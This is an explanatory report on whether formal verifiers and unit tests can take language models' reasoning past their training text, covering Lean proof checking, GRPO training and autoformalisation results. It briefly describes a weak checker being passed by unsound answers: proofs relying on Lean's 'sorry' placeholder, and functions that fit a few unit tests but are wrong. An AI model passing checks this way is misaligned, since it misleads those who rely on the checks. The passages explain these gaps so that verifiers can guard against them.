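# Can formal verifiers and unit tests take language models' reasoning beyond their training text?

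## What would it mean for a model to reason beyond its training text?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to continue text by practising on a very large amount of it. In recent years developers have also trained these models against verifiers, or checkers, which take a proposed answer and return pass or fail, or a score. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of a mathematical proof that someone has written as code. A unit test runs software on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one. Neither looks up the answer in human writing, so a checker might take a model to conclusions that its training text would not have given it. People who disagree about this often mean different things by "beyond".

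### Text, samples and trial and error

Training starts from a network whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, have random values. The training text is split into trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, SmolLM3, a small open model, trained on 11.2 trillion tokens (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Training rewards only good predictions of how the text continues, and nobody labels the text as true or false. The resulting network is called a base model.

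To get an answer out of it, a user supplies a prompt. The software draws a next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. This is sampling. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a problem *x* is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) writes as

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

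where $y_{<t}$ stands for everything the model has already produced. Because the draws are random, the same prompt gives different answers on different occasions, and a model has a success rate on a problem, somewhere between never and always. Success rates also fall fast with length. If a solution needs ten choices in a row and the model makes each one correctly half the time, the complete solution comes out once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 samples.

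Reinforcement learning adds a phase of trial and error. The model samples answers, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker assigns the scores. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which a deterministic verifier assigns +1 or −1 without human judgment. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as the latest of three stages in the development of reasoning models: at first they guessed answers directly, then users prompted them to write out intermediate steps, and now training teaches them to do so.

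### The view that models only recombine text

The best-known statement of this view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They argue from linguistics that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model has no access to meaning because its training data contain only forms. They call such a model a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" using statistics about how those forms combine. They were writing about BERT and GPT-3, which had learned only from text. Their claim is about meaning, not about which answers a model can reach, so someone could accept it in full and still expect a model to produce a correct new proof occasionally.

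Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, applied a version of the view to reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls the models "n-gram models on steroids" (an n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it) and describes what they do as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored text exactly, a language model rebuilds a plausible completion word by word, mixing text as it goes. In his account, this mixing explains both the models' apparent creativity and their confident errors.

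His evidence came from Blocks World, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a required order. GPT-4 solved about 30 per cent of them. His group then replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated ones, without changing the puzzles' logic, and GPT-4's score collapsed. Standard planning programs could still solve the renamed puzzles. This is a good test because new names should hurt a system that retrieves familiar wording but not one that works from the rules.

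Newer results on this test weaken the strong form of the view, though. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that, out of 600 renamed puzzles, GPT-4 solved one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet none, while two newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, solved 317 and 256. Both reasoning models scored about 97 per cent on the puzzles with ordinary names, so the renaming cut their scores by around half, and they also had trouble with larger puzzles. That fits a partial dependence on familiar wording. The rise from almost none to about half is harder to reconcile with the strong form of the view, unless the puzzles had leaked into the training text, which is possible since the benchmark was public.

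As a working hypothesis, Kambhampati now places the models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). He spoke after a general-purpose OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in geometry, and he did not dispute the result. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons as a human would. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agrees that the method works, but she wants the models to get right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them where nobody can check the result.

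Much of this dispute is about how a model arrives at an answer. Calling that process "approximate retrieval" limits which answers the model can reach only if everything it retrieves was already in the human text. Training against a checker can make that assumption false. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves describe such training as compiling "reasoning into retrieval": the checker's passes gradually change what the model is likely to produce, while the network generates tokens exactly as before. If they are right, a model could rely entirely on retrieval and still produce something that no person wrote.

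### The view that outside feedback changes this

David Silver, known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner for his work on reinforcement learning, argue the opposite in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They say that imitating people cannot be enough, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from existing human data. Rewards based on people's opinions do not help much either, because if an expert scores a proposal before anyone has tried it, the model cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment after the model has acted. Without such rewards, they write, a model becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and more text from the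 same period would not have corrected it.

The essay's mathematical example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that works inside a proof assistant. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with the checker. These counts show that nearly all the practice material was machine-made, but they don't show how many of the generated proofs contained an idea absent from the human ones. The essay also claims that human data are close to exhausted, but gives no figures.

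### Four senses of "beyond"

So the parrot and the echo chamber are both claims about a boundary, and the boundary can lie in several places.

- A new instance of a known kind. Ask a model to multiply two eight-digit numbers. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ such pairs, some 360 times the number of tokens in SmolLM3's entire training text, so almost none of the products can have appeared there. The method for getting them did.
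- A new combination of known skills. Suppose the training text explains chess notation and also explains the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, but never uses them together. A model that solves a chess problem set in the cipher has combined the two.
- An answer outside the base model's effective support, meaning the set of outputs it produces often enough to appear in a realistic number of samples. Say the base model writes a correct proof of some lemma once in a billion tries. Someone who draws 1,000 samples has about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it. If the same model writes the proof once in ten tries after further training, it has passed this boundary, even if the lemma is a century old.
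- A result new to everyone. The geometry problem of May 2026 is an example: it concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the model's answer was one that mathematicians did not have.

The word "effective" is necessary because a standard network gives every possible string of tokens some probability above zero, so strictly speaking nothing lies outside a base model's reach. "New to everyone" refers to results that nobody had a routine for obtaining. This excludes the product of two random eight-digit numbers, even though that product is probably new to everyone in a literal sense.

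A model need not cross these boundaries in a fixed order. A base model might find the solution to an open problem within a few hundred samples, which would make the result new to everyone but well inside the model's effective support. Training might also push a model past its old support to a proof that graduate students already know. So models trained with RLVR could make discoveries even if RLVR only sharpens what the base model could already do, and a famous discovery would not show that RLVR had extended the base model's range.

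### What a pass adds

The argument for verifiers starts from the point, which van Duijn and colleagues note, that it is typically easier to see whether an output is good than to create one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The check also doesn't depend on what anyone has written, so the multiplication would give the same result even if a model had read in a thousand documents that 8,051 is prime.

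A system with a verifier therefore contains two separate functions. The first, *P*(*y* | *x*), is the probability that the model produces an answer, which it learned from text. The second, which *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* writes as *V*(*y* | *x*), estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The value of *V* depends on logic if *V* is a proof assistant, on execution if it is a test run, and again on human text if it is a trained network.

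Information theory measures how much information *V* contributes. An event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. If an answer succeeds once in 1,024 tries, a pass carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. In the earlier example of a solution with ten choices, each with a half chance of being right, a pass settles all ten. A fail on the same problem carries only about 0.0014 bits because failure was almost certain. A pass on a problem the model always gets right carries no information.

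This count applies to someone who knows only the model's success rate. A model that can already recognise its own bad answers gains less information from being told which ones are wrong. Models seemed to be poor at recognising them in 2023, when Kambhampati cited two studies from his laboratory in which models did worse after criticising their own solutions, because they passed wrong answers and rejected right ones. Newer models may well judge themselves better. Though sceptical about models, Kambhampati recommended at the time that they be paired with a sound external verifier.

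### The objection that a checker proposes nothing

A pass from a verifier selects among answers the model has already produced, but gives no hint of how to produce one. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the base model must be able to generate at least one correct solution within a feasible number of guesses, because otherwise the verifier has nothing to select and training has no signal. If the success rate is exactly zero, each check carries zero bits of information because it was certain to fail.

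Even when a model has a nonzero chance of passing a check, it may need an impractical number of tries. A pass worth *b* bits, meaning one that has probability 2⁻ᵇ, takes 2ᵇ tries on average. Ten bits take about a thousand tries, and thirty take about a billion. A proof that the model would write with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would take more than 10³⁰ tries, which is more than any computer will ever run.

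The objection is correct, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. A program that types random characters also has a nonzero chance of printing any given proof, but nobody would say that the proof was "already in" the program. Saying that "the model could already do it" is meaningful only as a claim about how often the model does it, and training changes that rate.

Training can also raise a proof's odds in stages. Suppose the hundred-bit proof breaks into ten parts of ten bits each, the checker can pass each part separately, and training on each success makes that part close to certain. The search then takes roughly 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 tries. This estimate depends on both the checker and the training. A checker that scores only the finished proof gives no credit for the first part, and training on one part may not help with the next. Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether RLVR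 progresses this way in practice or mostly raises the odds of answers the model could already reach.

### Every theorem is already in the axioms

A sceptic could also argue on purely logical grounds that a model that proves a theorem has only derived what its training text already implied. A theorem follows from its axioms whether or not anyone has proved it. The usual axioms of mathematics fit on a page and surely appear in every large training corpus.

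By that standard, no mathematician has gone beyond the text either, so the standard can't distinguish one reasoner from another. It ignores how much computation it takes to derive consequences from axioms. A simple program can list all possible proofs in order of length and will eventually reach every provable theorem. But for a proof of 20 steps with 50 permissible moves at each, there are 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, sequences to try, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. Someone who finds the right sequence in a week has accomplished something beyond knowing the axioms. This is also why a pass can give ten bits of information to a reasoner with limited time, even though logic had already fixed the outcome. A reasoner who could see every consequence of the axioms at once would learn nothing from it.

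Unit tests are similar, since a program, its inputs and the rules of its language normally determine its output, and running the program shows what that output is. Most of the grounded signals that Silver and Sutton list, such as heart rates and carbon dioxide readings, are different because nobody could deduce them from a book. A proof assistant can help a model reach distant consequences of what people have written down, but it cannot measure anything, and it can check only statements that someone has managed to express in its language.

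## How do Lean and unit tests decide that an answer is right?

A person or a model expresses a statement in Lean by writing it as a type. In ordinary programming, types distinguish kinds of data, so a compiler rejects a program that tries to divide the integer 7 by the text "seven". Lean also uses types for mathematical statements and their proofs. In the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, the statement 2 + 2 = 4 has the type Prop, short for "proposition", and any expression whose type is 2 + 2 = 4 is a proof of it. The statement 2 + 2 = 5 is also a valid type, but no expression has that type. Lean therefore checks a proof by working out the type of an expression and comparing it with the statement.

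### A short proof, line by line

A beginners' exercise from ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. A slightly shortened version of the proof looks like this:

```lean
theorem even_sum (x y : ℤ) (hx : Even x) (hy : Even y) :
    Even (x + y) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hy
  use j + k
  rw [hj, hk]
  ring
```

The first two lines state that, given integers *x* and *y*, a proof `hx` that *x* is even, and a proof `hy` that *y* is even, *x* + *y* is also even. In Lean's library, "*x* is even" means that *x* = *r* + *r* for some integer *r*, so a proof of evenness is a pair consisting of the number *r* and a proof that *x* = *r* + *r*.

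The word `by` introduces a list of tactics, which are commands for building a proof in steps. According to Lean's reference manual, a tactic either fails or succeeds, and when it succeeds it leaves zero or more goals to prove.

| Tactic | Effect | Goal that remains |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hx` | Unpacks `hx` into a number *j* and the fact *x* = *j* + *j* | *x* + *y* is even |
| `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hy` | Does the same for *y*, giving *y* = *k* + *k* | *x* + *y* is even |
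| `use j + k` | Proposes *j* + *k* as the number to double | *x* + *y* = (*j* + *k*) + (*j* + *k*) |
| `rw [hj, hk]` | Substitutes for *x* and *y* | (*j* + *j*) + (*k* + *k*) = (*j* + *k*) + (*j* + *k*) |
| `ring` | Rearranges both sides by the rules of algebra | None |

As the tactics run, they build a single expression called the proof term. Here, it is a function that takes *x*, *y* and the two pairs showing that *x* and *y* are even. It returns a third pair, which contains *j* + *k* and a proof that doubling this sum gives *x* + *y*.

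Lean then passes the term to its kernel, which works out the term's type and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. The kernel is deliberately small. *What is the kernel?* explains that it has to work out types, carry out computations inside expressions and decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and that a small program for doing this is easier to trust than a full proof assistant. Tactics can be very elaborate, because a bug in one leads at worst to a confusing error message. Similarly, the kernel's result doesn't depend on whether a language model found the proof by guesswork or by copying.

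### What a model sees when a step fails

Suppose that a model has written the first three tactics and then tries to finish with `exact hj`, which offers the fact *x* = *j* + *j* as the thing to prove. Lean returns an error. In the format that Lean's documentation gives for programs that send it code, the message would be:

```
type mismatch
  hj
has type
  x = j + j : Prop
but is expected to have type
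  x + y = j + k + (j + k) : Prop
```

So the model learns which line failed, what it supplied and what the goal required, and it can use this to try again. Each new attempt can be checked quickly. In math-ai-org's *MathCode*, a tool that language models use to write Lean, a check takes about 0.4 seconds if Lean is already running, compared with about 30 seconds if it isn't.

Lean sometimes reports a mistake later than the line that caused it. If the model writes `use j * k` instead of `use j + k`, Lean accepts that line, because a proof may propose any integer. But the goal becomes *x* + *y* = *jk* + *jk*, which is false when *x* = 2 and *y* = 4, and the proof fails at `ring`, two lines below the error. The theorem is still true. A failure rules out only the attempted proof and doesn't settle whether the statement is true.

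Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for any missing proof. People use it while drafting, and Lean compiles the file with only a warning, so anyone using Lean as a verifier has to reject proofs that depend on it. A built-in command reveals these proofs by listing the axioms behind a theorem, and Lean's guide to validating proofs names three standard axioms that are harmless. If the kernel accepts a proof that uses no other axioms, the formal statement follows from those three and the library's definitions, provided the kernel has no bug. These checks don't establish that the statement means what its author intended.

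### Mathlib

The definition of `Even` in the example comes from Mathlib, the shared library that supplies most of the vocabulary for mathematics in Lean. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives its size as nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code by more than 700 contributors. It had passed two million lines on 28 October 2025, as van Doorn (2025) announced in *2 million*, so it grew by about a quarter in a year. (Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, replied that he had heard over 300,000 of the lines were blank.)

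People review contributions to Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang counts 60 reviewers, including 28 maintainers who can accept contributions. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that the library covers most of undergraduate mathematics, much of what graduate students learn and a few research topics.

A model can cite a known theorem within that range instead of proving it again. Outside that range, someone has to write the missing definitions before anyone can state the problem. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources and found that success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and lemmas.

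### How translation into Lean became practical

Until recently, people did this work by hand. The formal version of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In autoformalisation, an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into a formal version. Hales says that this became practical in 2026, and dates the main steps as follows.

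- September 2025: the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem, with people stepping in whenever the AI got stuck.
- January 2026: Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of topology in two weeks, covering much of a standard textbook. He used a different proof assistant, one based on set theory.
- March 2026: Math Inc. formalised the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines that later pruning cut to 200,000.
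- May 2026: a group at Meta formalised a large part of 26 textbooks.
- September 2026: Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its model Claude had written in 11 days. Four days later OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result, on fluid equations with an outside force, together with a Lean proof.

For comparison, a British research council gave Buzzard a five-year grant in 2024 to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. He originally aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, as the magazine Plus reported. Anthropic's project used dozens of Claude agents and about six billion tokens of output. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which, and the finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

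The agents followed a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, so the main mathematical ideas were already in human text. They added every step that such a text leaves out, in a language that still lacked most of the necessary background. Of the four senses of "beyond", this is closest to a new combination of known skills, though on an enormous scale.

Individual mathematicians can now do similar things. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes formalising a well-known theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations with collaborators in roughly 48 hours. The result was 414,000 lines, about a sixth of the size of Mathlib. Sixty volunteer reviewers could not read code at that rate. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal of formalising everything, but they worry about calls to do it as fast as possible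 and expect a badly run effort to do lasting damage.

### Who writes the statement?

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two jobs that are both called "autoformalisation". In the first, somebody has already translated the theorem's statement correctly, and the AI only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI translates a whole text, including its definitions and statements, and has to preserve its meaning. Lean's kernel can fully check the first job. In the second, it can confirm that the proofs are valid, but it can't check whether the meaning was preserved because it has nothing to compare the translation with, and mistranslations do happen.

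People therefore tend to keep control of the statements. For AutoformBench, mathematicians wrote and audited all 341 target statements and left the proofs to the models. Anthropic used a separate tool to confirm that its version of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one already in Mathlib. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that stops and asks a paper's author whenever a statement has more than one reading, on the grounds that only the author knows what it should say. When developers use autoformalisation to mass-produce practice problems, as they did for AlphaProof, nobody can check each one this carefully.

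Reading a Lean statement takes some skill, but far less than writing a proof. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if they never write any. Taylor says about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that the results of his own papers had been translated correctly.

### Comparing a final answer

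The simplest verifier checks only the model's final answer, not its reasoning. A short program extracts that answer and compares it with the correct answer stored for that problem, treating equivalent forms such as 1/4 and 0.25 as equal.

A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4 and passes a check of the final answer, even though the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 when the right answer is 1/3. Lean would reject any proof that used this method as a general rule. A model can also pass by luck. A blind guess is right one time in four on a multiple-choice question with four options, and one time in a thousand when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

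This kind of checker also requires someone to know the answer in advance, so it can't confirm a result that is new to everyone, though it could still help push a model past its old effective support. Lean needs only a statement of the question. *Mathematics in Lean* states Fermat's Last Theorem in a single line and puts `sorry` where the proof should go, and anyone who can state an open problem in Lean can do the same.

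### Running a program on chosen inputs

Suppose a model has to write a function that adds the whole numbers from 0 to *n* and produces the function below. The four lines after it are the unit tests, each with an input and the expected output.

```python
def total(n):
    return 2**n - 1

assert total(0) == 0
assert total(1) == 1
assert total(2) == 3
assert total(3) == 6
```

The function is wrong because it doubles a number repeatedly where it should be adding. It correctly returns 0, 1 and 3 on the first three inputs, but fails the fourth test, where it returns 7 instead of 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. With only the first three tests, it would have passed, and training would have pushed the model towards this answer.

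More tests help, but they don't close the gap. The formula

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$$

passes all four, because the second term is zero at 0, 1, 2 and 3. At 4 it gives 34 instead of 10. The same trick produces a wrong function for any finite list of tests.

Few programmers or models would write that formula by accident, but rare bugs are a more realistic worry. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes 100 randomly chosen tests about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. Tests prove a program correct only when they cover every possible input, which is feasible for a function of a single byte, which has 256 possible values, but not for one that accepts any whole number.

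A test can check an answer without containing it, unlike a final-answer check. In the example of 8,051, it can multiply two proposed factors and compare the product with that number. Tests of this kind can verify a result that nobody had before.

### Proofs about programs

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so a programmer can write a function in it and then prove something about that function. The slides of *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and AI Collaboration* do this for the same sum, with a proof that an AI found. The function and the claim come to four lines:

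```lean
def total : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => (n + 1) + total n
theorem total_eq (n : Nat) : 2 * total n = n * (n + 1)
```

The theorem covers every *n* and is proved by induction. At *n* = 0 both sides are 0. If the claim holds for some *n*, then twice the next total is 2(*n* + 1) + *n*(*n* + 1), which equals (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), as the claim requires for *n* + 1. So the claim holds for 1 because it holds for 0, for 2 because it holds for 1, and so on.

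The same argument shows what is wrong with 2ⁿ − 1. The first step works. In the second, the two sides differ by *n*(*n* − 1), which is zero for *n* = 0 and *n* = 1 but not for *n* = 2. So the claim carries from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, but not from 2 to 3. The fourth test failed at the same place, but with this argument nobody had to think of trying 3.

Few companies run their products in Lean itself, so they combine proofs with tests. Amazon's cloud division has a language called Cedar for rules about who may access what. Emina Torlak, who works on it, says on Lean's website that her team proves properties of Cedar's core components in Lean and continuously tests the production code, written in the language Rust, against the Lean version. The proofs cover all inputs to the Lean version, but the tests compare the production code with it only on the inputs tried.

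The three checkers differ in what a pass guarantees, in what it costs and in what somebody has to write down beforehand:

| | Final-answer check | Unit tests | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass guarantees | The final answer matches the stored one. The reasoning may be wrong. | The program behaves as expected on the inputs tried. | The formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, in every case it covers. |
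| Cost of a check | Almost nothing | One run of the program per test | About 0.4 seconds for a quick check in MathCode, and more for long proofs. The model also has to write out every step. |
| Who writes the specification | Someone who already knows the answer | Someone who knows the right outputs, or a property that they must have | Someone who can state the claim in Lean, with or without knowing a proof |

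## How is a pass or fail turned into a better model?

Developers can use a checker's result at answer time to decide which answer the user gets, without changing the model's weights (its parameters). They can also use the result in training to change the weights, so the model behaves differently afterwards, even on problems that nobody checks.

### At answer time

The simplest method is to sample many answers and keep one that passes. If each sample is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right, known as pass@k, is

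$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model proves a certain lemma in one try out of ten on average, its chance of proving it at least once in 16 tries, called pass@16, is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. Lean can pick out the correct proof, so the user gets one about 81 per cent of the time. The model hasn't improved, though, and the next lemma of the same difficulty will take another 16 samples for the same chance of success.

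A final-answer check can't be used here because it requires already knowing the answer. Software can instead take a vote, choosing the most common answer among the samples. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent without changing the model's weights. Voting helps only on problems where the right answer is already the most common one.

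Another option is repair, in which the software adds the failed attempt and the error message to the prompt, then samples again. The weights stay the same, but the new prompt *x* may make a correct answer *y* much more likely under *P*(*y* | *x*). Unlike a bare fail, an error message can identify the faulty line.

Developers can also train a model to use feedback better. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a student model attempts a problem and a teacher model comments on each attempt until the student gives a valid solution or runs out of turns. The student then trains on the successful dialogues. The teacher has private information about the problem, so its comments can reveal more than a compiler's error message would.

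Whatever a model works out during a repair is lost when the session ends, unless someone trains on it. (Some systems do train on variants of a single problem while trying to solve it, which blurs the distinction.)

### Keeping the passes and retraining

The most direct way to train a model on a checker's results is to filter its answers. A developer samples the model's answers to many problems, discards those that fail, trains the model on the rest as if they were ordinary text, and repeats with the improved model. This is called expert iteration, after a 2017 method for the board game Hex in which a slow search served as the expert and a network learned to imitate its moves.

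STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) applied the idea to written reasoning in 2022. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question and was trained only on reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, STaR gave it the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared filtering answers from the starting model with filtering fresh answers from the model as it trained. The two did about equally well early on, but fresh answers gave clearly better results later, when the starting model's answers no longer resembled the current model's. Filtering is still used. Guo and colleagues, for example, ran a round of it between two phases of reinforcement learning when they built the finished DeepSeek-R1.

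Filtering does not directly use the failed answers. If a model makes the same mistake in 90 out of 100 answers, filtering leaves those 90 out of the training data.

### Group relative policy optimisation

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses the fails too. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that produces the answers.) For each problem, the model samples a group of *G* answers, and the checker gives each one a reward *r*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

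$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each fail gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other results for a group of eight are:

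| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare pass or a rare fail therefore gets a large push. Some versions, such as the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), leave out the division, which would give +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each fail in the example with two passes.

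Training then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, given here in the form that Guo and colleagues use:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. With ε = 0.2, a passing answer gets no further push from the batch once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. The last term measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets how strongly training pulls it back. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so their model could move far from where it started.

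An older method, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory.

In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a proof passes despite a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely. If a long program fails because of one wrong character, training makes all the correct lines less likely too. These errors partly average out, because useful steps should appear more often in passes than in fails. A wrong answer that passes is reinforced as much as a correct one.

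Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information on average, so all the results together carried at most about 0.7 megabytes. That is very little compared with the trillions of tokens a base model typically learns from, which suggests that the training mostly drew on what the model had already learned from text. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that base models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

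### When every answer fails

If none of the answers in a group passes, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all of them pass. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains both passes and fails:

$$s(p;G)=1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

If the model's success rate is 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 attempts has about a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a success, so the model gets something to learn from in only about 1 in 63 groups. With a success rate of 1 in 10, the chance is 81 per cent.

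The number of problems this affects depends on the model. In *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answered about 78,000 maths problems eight times each. Only 12.2 per cent of the problems produced a mixture of passes and fails. The model failed every time on 6.3 per cent and passed every time on the rest, so most of the waste came from problems that were too easy. For small models, more of the problems are too hard. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, solved fewer than half the problems in a common training set even with 32 tries at each.

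A model can fail a problem it is able to solve if a length limit stops it before it finishes. When Lu and colleagues raised the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens on a harder subset of their problems, the share that the model never solved fell from 33.1 to 10.6 per cent.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every answer failed and the model's performance. This doesn't establish that the lack of signal from those problems lowered performance, since a weaker model would fail on more problems anyway.

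The obvious fixes don't get far:

- Discarding uniform groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, keeps only groups with at least one pass and one fail. This avoids wasted updates, but it drops the hardest problems altogether.
- Sampling more. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 700 samples to have an even chance of one pass. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, doubled the group from 32 to 64 answers, and the average score of their main model went from 23.4 to 23.2 per cent.
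- Rewarding variety. Qu and colleagues added a bonus for less predictable output. The model's choices became more and more random, and it solved hardly any more of the hard problems.

Training with a checker can sometimes turn a very rare success into a fairly common one without any other help. Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 128 times in a row. On new samples the model's pass@16 for this set was 7.4 per cent, so it could still occasionally solve some of them, and ordinary GRPO raised the figure to 32.9 per cent. When they trained on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until a chance success, and then rose quickly.

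### Remedies that bring in outside information

Qu and colleagues got further by giving the model the opening of a human-written solution. For each hard problem, they looked for the shortest opening that let the model succeed once, then trained on a mixture of prompts with and without it. When they tested the model without any openings, its pass@16 on the hard problems was 42.5 per cent, compared with 32.9 per cent for ordinary GRPO. *Max Out GRPO Signal* uses the same kind of hint to adjust difficulty, since a longer opening makes the problem easier.

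Qu and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate the full human solutions, which worked much worse. The model then solved 2.0 per cent of the hard problems on a single try, compared with 13.6 per cent with ordinary GRPO and 15.5 per cent with the openings of human solutions. The human text helped as a starting point, but training the model to copy it did harm. In one example they examined, the trained model's unaided solution reused ideas from the human opening. In such cases the checker strengthened an idea that a person had supplied.

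Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put worked examples in the prompt and gradually withdrew them. At the start, half of the prompts contained two solved examples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Their most practical test was Q, a language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code and evaluates expressions from right to left. The results on 136 test problems were:

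| Method | Outputs that were valid Q | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.1% | 0.0% |
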